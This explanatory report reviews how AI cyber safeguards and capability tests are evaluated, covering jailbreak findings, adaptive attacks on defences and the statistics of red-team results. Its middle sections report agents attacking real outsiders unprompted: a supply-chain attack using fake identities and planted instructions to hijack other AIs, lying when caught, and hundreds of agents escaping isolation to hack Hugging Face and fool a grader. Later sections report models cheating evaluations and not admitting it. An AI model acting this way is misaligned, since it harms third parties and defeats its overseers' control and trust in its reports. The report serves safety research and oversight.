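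OpenAI had already searched for such jailbreaks. Its automated red-teaming used more than 700,000 hours of computing on AI chips, and four private organisations tested the safeguards for over a month. OpenAI fixed everything those organisations found before the launch. UK AISI still kept finding more, which shows that a new team can still find jailbreaks after a developer has fixed everything another team found.

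That experience matters for Astra, whose published results look better. Four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, which required getting the model to do forbidden things while leaving its abilities largely intact. This result is encouraging but may partly reflect their methods and the strict criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company added protections against them.

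Six hours of expert work is a small obstacle for a well-funded criminal group, though an attacker might need more or less time than that. Government testers have expertise and access that most attackers lack. But attackers can share a working jailbreak, so only one has to find it, and they may need less expert time if they can automate the search. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

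### From report to repair and retest

In February 2025, UK AISI proposed principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. In May, it published an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The example was meant to help developers act on the results of safeguard tests.

A safety case would help because finding a jailbreak doesn't show whether a model is safe enough. Suppose a developer argues in its safety case that its safeguards will stop any attacker who has less than a week of expert help. A jailbreak that takes six hours would disprove that argument, but one that takes three months would not. The developer also has to state what evidence would change its mind after release, since a new tool could cut the three months to a day.

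After UK AISI reported the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards. UK AISI planned to test the final version but couldn't check whether the changes worked, because the copy it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reported that the final version blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks from its other external tests. That result doesn't show whether the changes stopped UK AISI's jailbreak, which was the one that had worked on every request.

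In the following rounds on GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported and worked to block them before launch, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones. For Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier tests and tried systematic variations of known attacks. None produced a working exploit on its benchmark.

So repairs seem to keep working against the jailbreaks they were designed for and close variants, but they offer much less protection against new ones. Even when a developer can reasonably say that it has fixed a particular jailbreak, it has to keep searching for others that may work just as well.

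Claude Fable 5 went through a more public version of this process. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards, and the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on the model, according to ThreatCluster. Anthropic then added a classifier that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use that method, though this figure doesn't cover other methods. The government has since lifted the controls (Quartz, 2026), and Anthropic has made Fable 5 available worldwide again.

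Anthropic also started a programme on HackerOne, a website where researchers report security flaws to companies, sometimes for a reward. When it announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic listed the kinds of harm its cyber classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. The list should make reports more useful, because researchers can check whether the classifiers were meant to block the answer they got.

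In September 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre considered how far ordinary cybersecurity methods could help with bypasses of AI safeguards. In ordinary software, a researcher usually reports a flaw privately, waits for the company to fix it and then publishes the details. This works well when the flaw is in a few lines of code that the company can replace. A jailbreak may exploit a general tendency of the model, and a fix may stop one version of the jailbreak but leave others working. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so the researcher may have to warn all of them. Publishing the details after only one company has fixed the problem could put the others at risk.

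### Attackers who adapt

Like the fixed hijacking tests, evaluations of new defences often use previously published attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted their methods to each one. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write the paper. The defences included special instructions to the model, extra training, separate filters and checks meant to be hidden from attackers.

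Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One agent defence that had allowed 2% of standard attacks to succeed allowed 96% of the new ones. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who together beat the defences in every scenario. On a selected group of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in each.

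Most of the 12 defences were meant to stop agent hijacking, but two mainly targeted jailbreaks by malicious users. Adaptive attacks succeeded against those two 98% and 100% of the time. The four separate filters, which are closest in purpose to a cyber classifier, did little better. Attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the other 71% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can show a defence is broken but can never prove it is robust. They also recommend giving human testers the details of every defence, much as Anthropic and OpenAI did for the government testers in 2025.

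The researchers deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort that would take. In the tests of filters, the automated attacker could also see the filter's confidence level, which a real user normally can't. The study therefore doesn't show that safeguards are pointless. The researchers call filters "useful" but limited, since they stop some unskilled and opportunistic attackers.

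OpenAI accepts that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and tries to make finding one take considerable time and effort. A longer search also gives it more chances to catch the attacker. By the end of the 2025 tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and triggered a large number of warnings. UK AISI's testers could continue only because OpenAI had switched off account bans. In normal use, the monitoring would probably have flagged them and eventually led to a ban.

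Banning an attacker's account helps less if the attacker can easily open another. Suppose developing a jailbreak sets off 200 warnings, each with a 2% chance of leading to a ban. The attacker would have less than a 2% chance of finishing on a single account (0.98^200 ≈ 0.018). But an attacker who could open a new account after every ban and continue from the same point would lose only about four accounts on average. Bans are therefore a much more serious obstacle when a new account requires a verified identity than when it requires only an email address.

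Detection may also be less effective against cyberattacks than against biological misuse. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help with many separate problems, which gives the company time to notice and intervene. But an agent can carry out many steps of a cyberattack in one session. If the attacker has a working jailbreak, monitoring has to detect the attack while the agent is running, because a ban the next day may come after the agent has copied the victim's files.

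## Agents that attack without being told to

Developers need to monitor running agents even when no user is misusing them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that agents in cyber tests had attacked people or organisations outside those tests. The testers had not ordered these attacks, and nobody had hijacked the agents.

### No attacker to block

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) calls such unsanctioned actions "uninstructed". The agencies count an action as instructed if the agent was obeying a planted instruction or a backdoor that someone built into the model. The operator's rules can be implicit. For example, a tester who asks an agent to break into a practice server may not think to add that it must leave the rest of the internet alone.

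In a cyber test, it is harder than in office work to say whether an agent attacked without being told to, because the tester did ask for an attack and the agent went wrong only in its choice of target or method.

Banning accounts and teaching agents to distrust what they read don't help when the user is honest and the request is legitimate. The developer has to limit what the model can reach, watch what it does and train it to stay within its task. In its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI therefore treats malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions as separate routes to severe harm.

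### UK AISI's incident

In July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models on an existing cyber range and a new one to compare the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. The agents had access to the open internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The developers' cyber classifiers were off, as is usual in capability tests.

Most runs went as planned, but in 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

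The most serious actions were part of an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. A Mythos 5 agent that nobody had hijacked proposed a change containing such code to a real project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review software. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. It also sent people messages and files to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code. Finally, it left hidden instructions to try to hijack other AI systems that found them.

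Another GitHub user publicly identified the code as malicious. The agent denied this, then replaced the code with a new version and claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

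UK AISI discovered the attack on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and the institute had no monitoring designed to track the runs in real time.

Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models did not overstep in any of their 44 runs. These percentages are imprecise. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity, and one agent left public messages inviting others on the same challenge to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. An agent that finds a half-finished attack may be more likely to continue it than to start one itself, so the nine runs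 were probably not independent.

### Why the agent kept going

UK AISI's basic explanation is that the agent was trying to finish its task. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

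The institute also blames its own decisions. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people, because it was unclear whether models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

UK AISI describes the evidence as mixed on whether the agent knew that its targets were real. According to iTnews, the agent reasoned at one point that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

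On 23 October, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a follow-up on why Mythos 5 attempted the supply-chain attack. The institute now attributes the attempt at least partly to the model's own tendencies. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5 after experimenting with the records of a different incident.

### The incidents at Anthropic and Irregular

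In late July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cyber tests in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests in environments run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

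In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In every run, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. According to the software company Hexnode, OpenAI disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website after a similar coincidence of names.

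Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent stole that company's login details and used them to get further into its systems. The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised the company was real.

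Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they were in a simulation and they seemed to believe it. It withdrew that interpretation in a later assessment. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from several points mid-attack and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

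The researchers also showed the same evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the attack. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. Anthropic calls the problem "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. Anthropic also found that the model was reckless, or willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

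The research model continued the attack in most of the reruns, which makes its decision to stop less reassuring. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearly stating what was off limits might therefore have stopped Opus 4.7, but Anthropic has less reason to think this would have stopped Mythos 5.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

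### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incidents at Anthropic each involved agents working alone, but at OpenAI hundreds worked together. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

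OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and login details for its internal messaging. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

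OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

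Most of these agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's grader worked so that they could fool it, not to find the answers to their tasks. Within hours, agents had found a way to produce the flags without exploiting the specified flaws. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

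Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause, as agents apparently turned to the board when they were stuck. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700, since (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

The agents influenced one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical". Testing each agent separately would not have shown how easily a group could overcome one member's doubts.

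OpenAI had warning signs in late May, when one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, staff responding to an outage rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board, but those leading the response did not know how the agents had been using it. Soon after the tests resumed, the agents had a new board. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

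The independent investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could redact confidential information, although Wijk and colleagues state that the only redactions important to their conclusions are those noted in the report. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts, even though other copies of that model had joined the attack. It sometimes described the agents' deception too charitably, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries that agents had made while testing ways to alter their records.

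### Turning the incident into a test

An accident shows that a behaviour is possible, but is little evidence of how often it will happen again. Testers can learn more by rebuilding the situation as a simulation, where nobody outside the test is at risk. They can run it many times on each new model and change one condition at a time.

On 28 September, UK AISI published a test using simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. In its summary of a report on tests of Astra, the website Plushcap lists attempted attacks on simulated open-source projects, the use of false identities and login details, and acting without sufficient permission.

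OpenAI, by contrast, reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because the overall rate can fall while one kind of violation becomes more common. Suppose a developer tests for ten kinds of violation, and nine of them each fall from 10% of runs to 4%, while supply-chain attacks rise from 2% to 8%. The average falls from 9.2% to 4.4%, although the new model is four times as likely to carry out a supply-chain attack. An average may also give a minor breach the same weight as an attack on a third party.

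Anthropic has also rebuilt its incidents as simulations. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The 30% figure overstates the danger if they would stop on the real internet, but it could be about right if they would wrongly conclude that a real network was simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

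Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not detect misalignment this severe. Those checks had never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but Anthropic has since added one.

### Keeping agents inside the test

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing. With support from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed its test design.

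Anthropic also temporarily stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. It now asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the rules in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The request appears to cover government testers as well as private ones. After the incidents, it is reasonable for a developer to set security conditions for the bodies that examine its models, but this could become a problem if a developer used such conditions to obstruct an unwelcome test.

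CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, published ten key practices with the NSA and CISA in October 2026. The practices are voluntary and cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Many of them correspond closely to what went wrong that summer.

| Problem in the tests | Remedy | Adopted or recommended by |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could reach the open internet, by design or by mistake | Block or tightly limit access unless a test needs it | UK AISI; Anthropic; NIST, NSA and CISA |
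| Nobody was watching the runs live | Monitor actions as they happen and stop a run that exceeds its limits | UK AISI; Anthropic |
| Prompts set no clear limits | State which targets and actions are allowed | Anthropic; NIST, NSA and CISA |
| Tasks had no permitted solution | Check each task before the test | UK AISI; Anthropic |
| Separate agents found ways to communicate | Use fresh equipment for each run where possible and restrict communication | NIST, NSA and CISA |
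| Staff did not act on early warnings | Decide in advance which events are serious and practise the response | NIST, NSA and CISA |

Anthropic now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a fault in the test leaves the internet reachable, the second wording is false, and the model may use it as evidence that everything it encounters is simulated. The instruction not to access the internet would still apply, although the model may disobey it.

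Testers should also red-team the test setup. Anthropic asks them to have the model try to escape from its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, before the real test begins. People should supervise the attempt closely and ideally run it inside a second sandbox. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend attacking the controls first, and advise testers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in a system's settings.

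Monitoring has to be fast. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, but during the attack on Hugging Face, one agent gave another a deadline of six minutes. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs and then alerts a person.

A monitor can also make the same mistake as the agent it watches. Anthropic found that new monitors designed to review models' reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

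### What a closed range costs

UK AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers can look up documentation, download tools and read about newly discovered flaws. An agent in a sealed range may fail because it lacks a program that an attacker could easily download, and testers may then underestimate how much the agent could help an attacker.

They can reduce this problem by putting common tools inside the range or allowing access to a short list of websites. UK AISI is building controls that it hopes will keep its tests as realistic as they need to be. Anthropic still allows internet access in some tests, and plans to work with the testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes too far.

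Another option is to simulate the internet, but a better simulation makes it harder for a model to distinguish real systems from simulated ones. As Anthropic pointed out, cyber ranges often contain realistic details, so a realistic target isn't proof that the exercise has gone wrong. A model that has been tested on hundreds of convincing fake companies has some reason to treat the next one as fake too.

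The new prompts also change what a test measures. If the prompt forbids attacks on outsiders, the test shows whether the agent obeys an explicit order, but not what it would do for a user who didn't think to give one. Testers probably need to measure capability in a closed range with strict orders, and to study the agent's tendencies separately in a simulation that omits the order and contains nobody it could harm.

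Pausing tests also had a drawback, because OpenAI released Astra on 3 September while UK AISI's riskiest cyber tests were still on hold. Astra was the company's first model to reach its "critical" threshold for cyber capability, as Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

### Did the tests reveal the danger or create it?

The testers had instructed the agents to attack something, switched off the classifiers and sometimes set impossible tasks. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* concludes that models do not necessarily go rogue by themselves, but people can easily set them up to attack. UK AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, and has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

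OpenAI's results partly support this view. In a test it built after the incident, running the model with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it first disclosed. A classifier can therefore stop some unsanctioned attacks if it checks the agent's commands as well as the user's request. It might do less well when a single harmful step occurs during ordinary programming work.

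UK AISI has no model to sell, and its report mostly made its own precautions look inadequate. That makes its disclosure hard to reconcile with some commentators' suspicion, reported by Out-Law, of a publicity stunt to show how powerful the models were.

But the test conditions do not seem to be the whole cause, because different models behaved differently under them. They did so in UK AISI's 122 runs, although the numbers are small and the faulty prompts may not have affected every model equally. Anthropic's simulation is better evidence because it put several models in the same situation, and Mythos 5 acted harmfully far more often than the newer models did.

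Some of the behaviour also began before the tests. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another during training in May, and severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common over one training run. To test the role of training directly, Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations.

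The most likely explanation is that training gave some models a tendency to pursue a task by harmful means, and the tests gave them the opportunity and strong encouragement to act on it. Finding that tendency was useful, but red-teaming meant to prevent cyberattacks had caused several, and Hugging Face and the companies in Anthropic's tests had not agreed to be targets.

Similar conditions can also occur outside the tests. Anthropic gives selected partners access to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and is preparing containment rules for those partners too. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to become comparably capable soon. People who run those models can leave out the classifiers and monitoring, and may unknowingly give an agent a task it cannot complete.

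## What a test result can prove

UK AISI broke the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, while four private organisations found no serious jailbreak for GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-5.6 result is much stronger evidence, because a single working jailbreak proves that the safeguards have a weakness. The Astra result proves only that those four teams found no serious jailbreak in the time they had.

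*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish the least an agent is capable of, but not the most. If an agent fails a dangerous task, testers can't conclude that the task is beyond it, because they don't know whether they got the best out of the model. In one benchmark of a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

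Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse. Testers only have to discover what an attacker could get a model to do, not everything it could do. If they are better at this than the attackers and still fail, that is some evidence that attackers would fail too. Developers can help by giving testers advantages that attackers lack, such as a model without safety training, but these advantages disappear if someone steals or publishes the model's parameters. Barnett and Thiergart expect good testers to outperform amateurs but perhaps not state hacking units. They also thought it very likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important dangers.

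A failed attack can be good evidence that safeguards work, though not a guarantee. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its safeguards have a flaw that a criminal group could find within a month. It hires a team that would find such a flaw 90% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls to about 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55). With a team that would find it 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%. The developer rarely knows how good its team is, but it could get a rough idea by planting some weaknesses and counting how many the team finds. Real flaws may be harder to spot than planted ones.

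### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose testers make 300 independent attacks, drawn at random from all the attacks a model will face, and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, but they can't rule out a lower rate.

An attack that works 1% of the time would still succeed about 10,000 times in a million attempts. If every attempt in a test fails, the upper limit on the true success rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. Testers would therefore need about three million attempts, all of them failures, to show at that confidence level that the rate is below one in a million.

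Medical researchers have the same difficulty with rare side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical evidence, warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a study detected no harm. It recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Readers of a red-teaming report can similarly ask what methods the testers used, how many attempts they made and how much time they spent.

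Instead of making millions of attempts, testers can sometimes extrapolate from a smaller number. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful reply, even when that probability was very small. The highest probability in a sample of queries rose predictably as the sample grew, which let them forecast failures for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. But *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that such forecasts require access to the distribution of inputs after release. Testers can reasonably estimate that distribution for ordinary users, but attackers change their inputs when the old ones stop working.

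### Three successes in ten

GPT-5.5 completed the cyber range The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as did the first version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested. The best single estimate of the success rate is 30%, but the true rate could be very different. The statisticians Park and Leemis use the same example of three successes in ten to compare ways of calculating this uncertainty. A cautious standard method gives a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%, and a less cautious one gives 11% to 60%.

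The cautious interval excludes only rates that would make the result unlikely. If the true rate were below 7%, three or more successes would occur less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above 65%, three or fewer would be just as unlikely. On average, an attacker would need about 15 runs per success at the bottom of this range, but fewer than two at the top.

So few attempts also make it hard to compare models. If two models each had a true success rate of 45%, their results over ten attempts each would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. More attempts reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would still extend from about 21% to 40%.

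### Why attackers are not a random sample

These calculations assume that the attacks tested are a random sample of real attacks. But real attackers look for an attack that works and then repeat it, so a safeguard that stops 99.9% of randomly chosen attacks may fail almost every time once someone finds one that gets through. This is why adaptive attackers could beat published defences that had reported attack success rates close to zero.

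Testers' attempts are rarely independent. If 300 attacks are rewordings of ten ideas, they may provide little more evidence than ten independent attempts. Ten failed attempts show only that the success rate is below about 26%.

Experts choose attacks that are more likely to work than an average user's, so 300 failed expert attacks are more reassuring than 300 failed random prompts. For the same reason, an expert's success rate overstates how often ordinary misuse would succeed. No formula shows how much to adjust either figure, so the 1% limit for random traffic can't be applied to a determined attacker.

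### Small computing budgets understate ability

Testers usually stop an agent when it has used a set number of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Until late 2025, this limit rarely affected cyber test results much, because agents tended to get stuck early. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that newer models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allowed.

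UK AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks on older and newer models with much larger budgets. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and gave the agents a tool that condensed their earlier work so they could keep going. The agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million.

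An average run at the larger limit cost about $10, which almost any criminal could afford. Testers pay far more in total because they need to run many tasks on several models, with repeats. Irregular suggests also reporting the cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 a run and a 5% success rate, each success costs $200. This figure usually falls at first as the budget grows, then rises when the extra tokens only prolong attempts that would fail anyway.

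In a wider comparison, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that computing budgets matter much more on some tests than on others. They studied 12 models on seven benchmarks, though not every model on every benchmark, and ran each task five times under each condition. All ten models in the capture-the-flag tests were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a test of medical conversations, increasing the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only about 0.3 points.

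UK AISI thinks extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can test whether an exploit works, so it can keep trying and learn from its failures. Tests with a small computing budget are therefore especially misleading in cybersecurity.

Testing with a small token budget also distorts estimates of how fast models are improving. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' time horizon from roughly two hours to 14. The higher figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in the institute's collection as of May 2026 took experts 12 hours. For models released over the previous year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The institute's estimate that horizons double every 4.7 months used the smaller budget, so the true pace may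 well have been faster.

### Cheating usually overstates ability

A completed task is conclusive proof of a capability only if the agent completed it in the way the testers intended. Barnett and Thiergart treat completion as conclusive without this condition. NIST describes evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. An agent that cheats this way is credited with a skill it hasn't shown.

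CAISI used an AI tool to search the records of its earlier tests for cheating, and people checked every successful case the tool found. According to NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*, some agents solved capture-the-flag tasks by finding published answers on the internet. They did this in 0.3% of the runs on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from past hacking competitions.

Cheating was more common on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, in which an agent must exploit a particular known flaw in a server. In 4.8% of runs, agents instead overwhelmed the server with traffic, and the scoring program counted this as a success. If a model's reported success rate were 20%, cheating at that rate would account for almost a quarter of its successes.

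A server crash is poor evidence that the agent can exploit the flaw, but it is reasonable evidence that the agent can cause damage in another way, since a crash is a real problem for the server's owner.

UK AISI measured how often agents tried to cheat in its cyber tests, whether or not they succeeded. An AI monitor read the full record of each run, and UK AISI checked the monitor against cases that people had identified. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

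Those are minimum rates, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. When asked, the models often failed to acknowledge cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. The institute also reviews the records of its published capability tests by hand, and believes that no successful cheating has inflated those results.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. UK AISI found no clear trend, but NIST cites an experiment by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. The results may differ because that experiment used deliberately impossible tasks, so models could score only by cheating.

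Cheating can also leave testers without a usable result. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR's estimate of the length of task the model could complete half the time depended almost entirely on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
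|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's ability, but counting cheating as failure may understate it, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly without the shortcut. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

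Some models can detect when they are being tested and may change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Good behaviour in a test can therefore be falsely reassuring.

### How results age

Test results also become outdated, sometimes before they are published. Anthropic had two versions of Mythos Preview, an early one and a much stronger one that it gave to selected partners. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some benchmark results came from the early version, which was about as good at cyber tasks as GPT-5.5. People who relied on those results concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special, which was true of the early version but not of the one Anthropic's partners received.

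A model can become more dangerous even if its developer never changes it. Someone may write better scaffolding, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo, and more attackers can afford longer runs as prices fall. Attackers also learn from one another. A test that found little danger therefore becomes less reassuring over time. A report of a successful jailbreak, however, overstates the weakness once the developer has fixed it.

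New models can make a finding out of date even faster. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest cyber range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two months before the first Astra, failed every time.

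UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with Astra. Testing the model alone can overstate the danger of the product, which has filters and account monitoring. It can also miss dangers that the product adds, such as the software flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

The tests also change. If a new model scores lower than expected in UK AISI's cyber tests, part of the reason may be the tighter limits on internet access since the July 2026 incident.

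### What imperfect tests can still do

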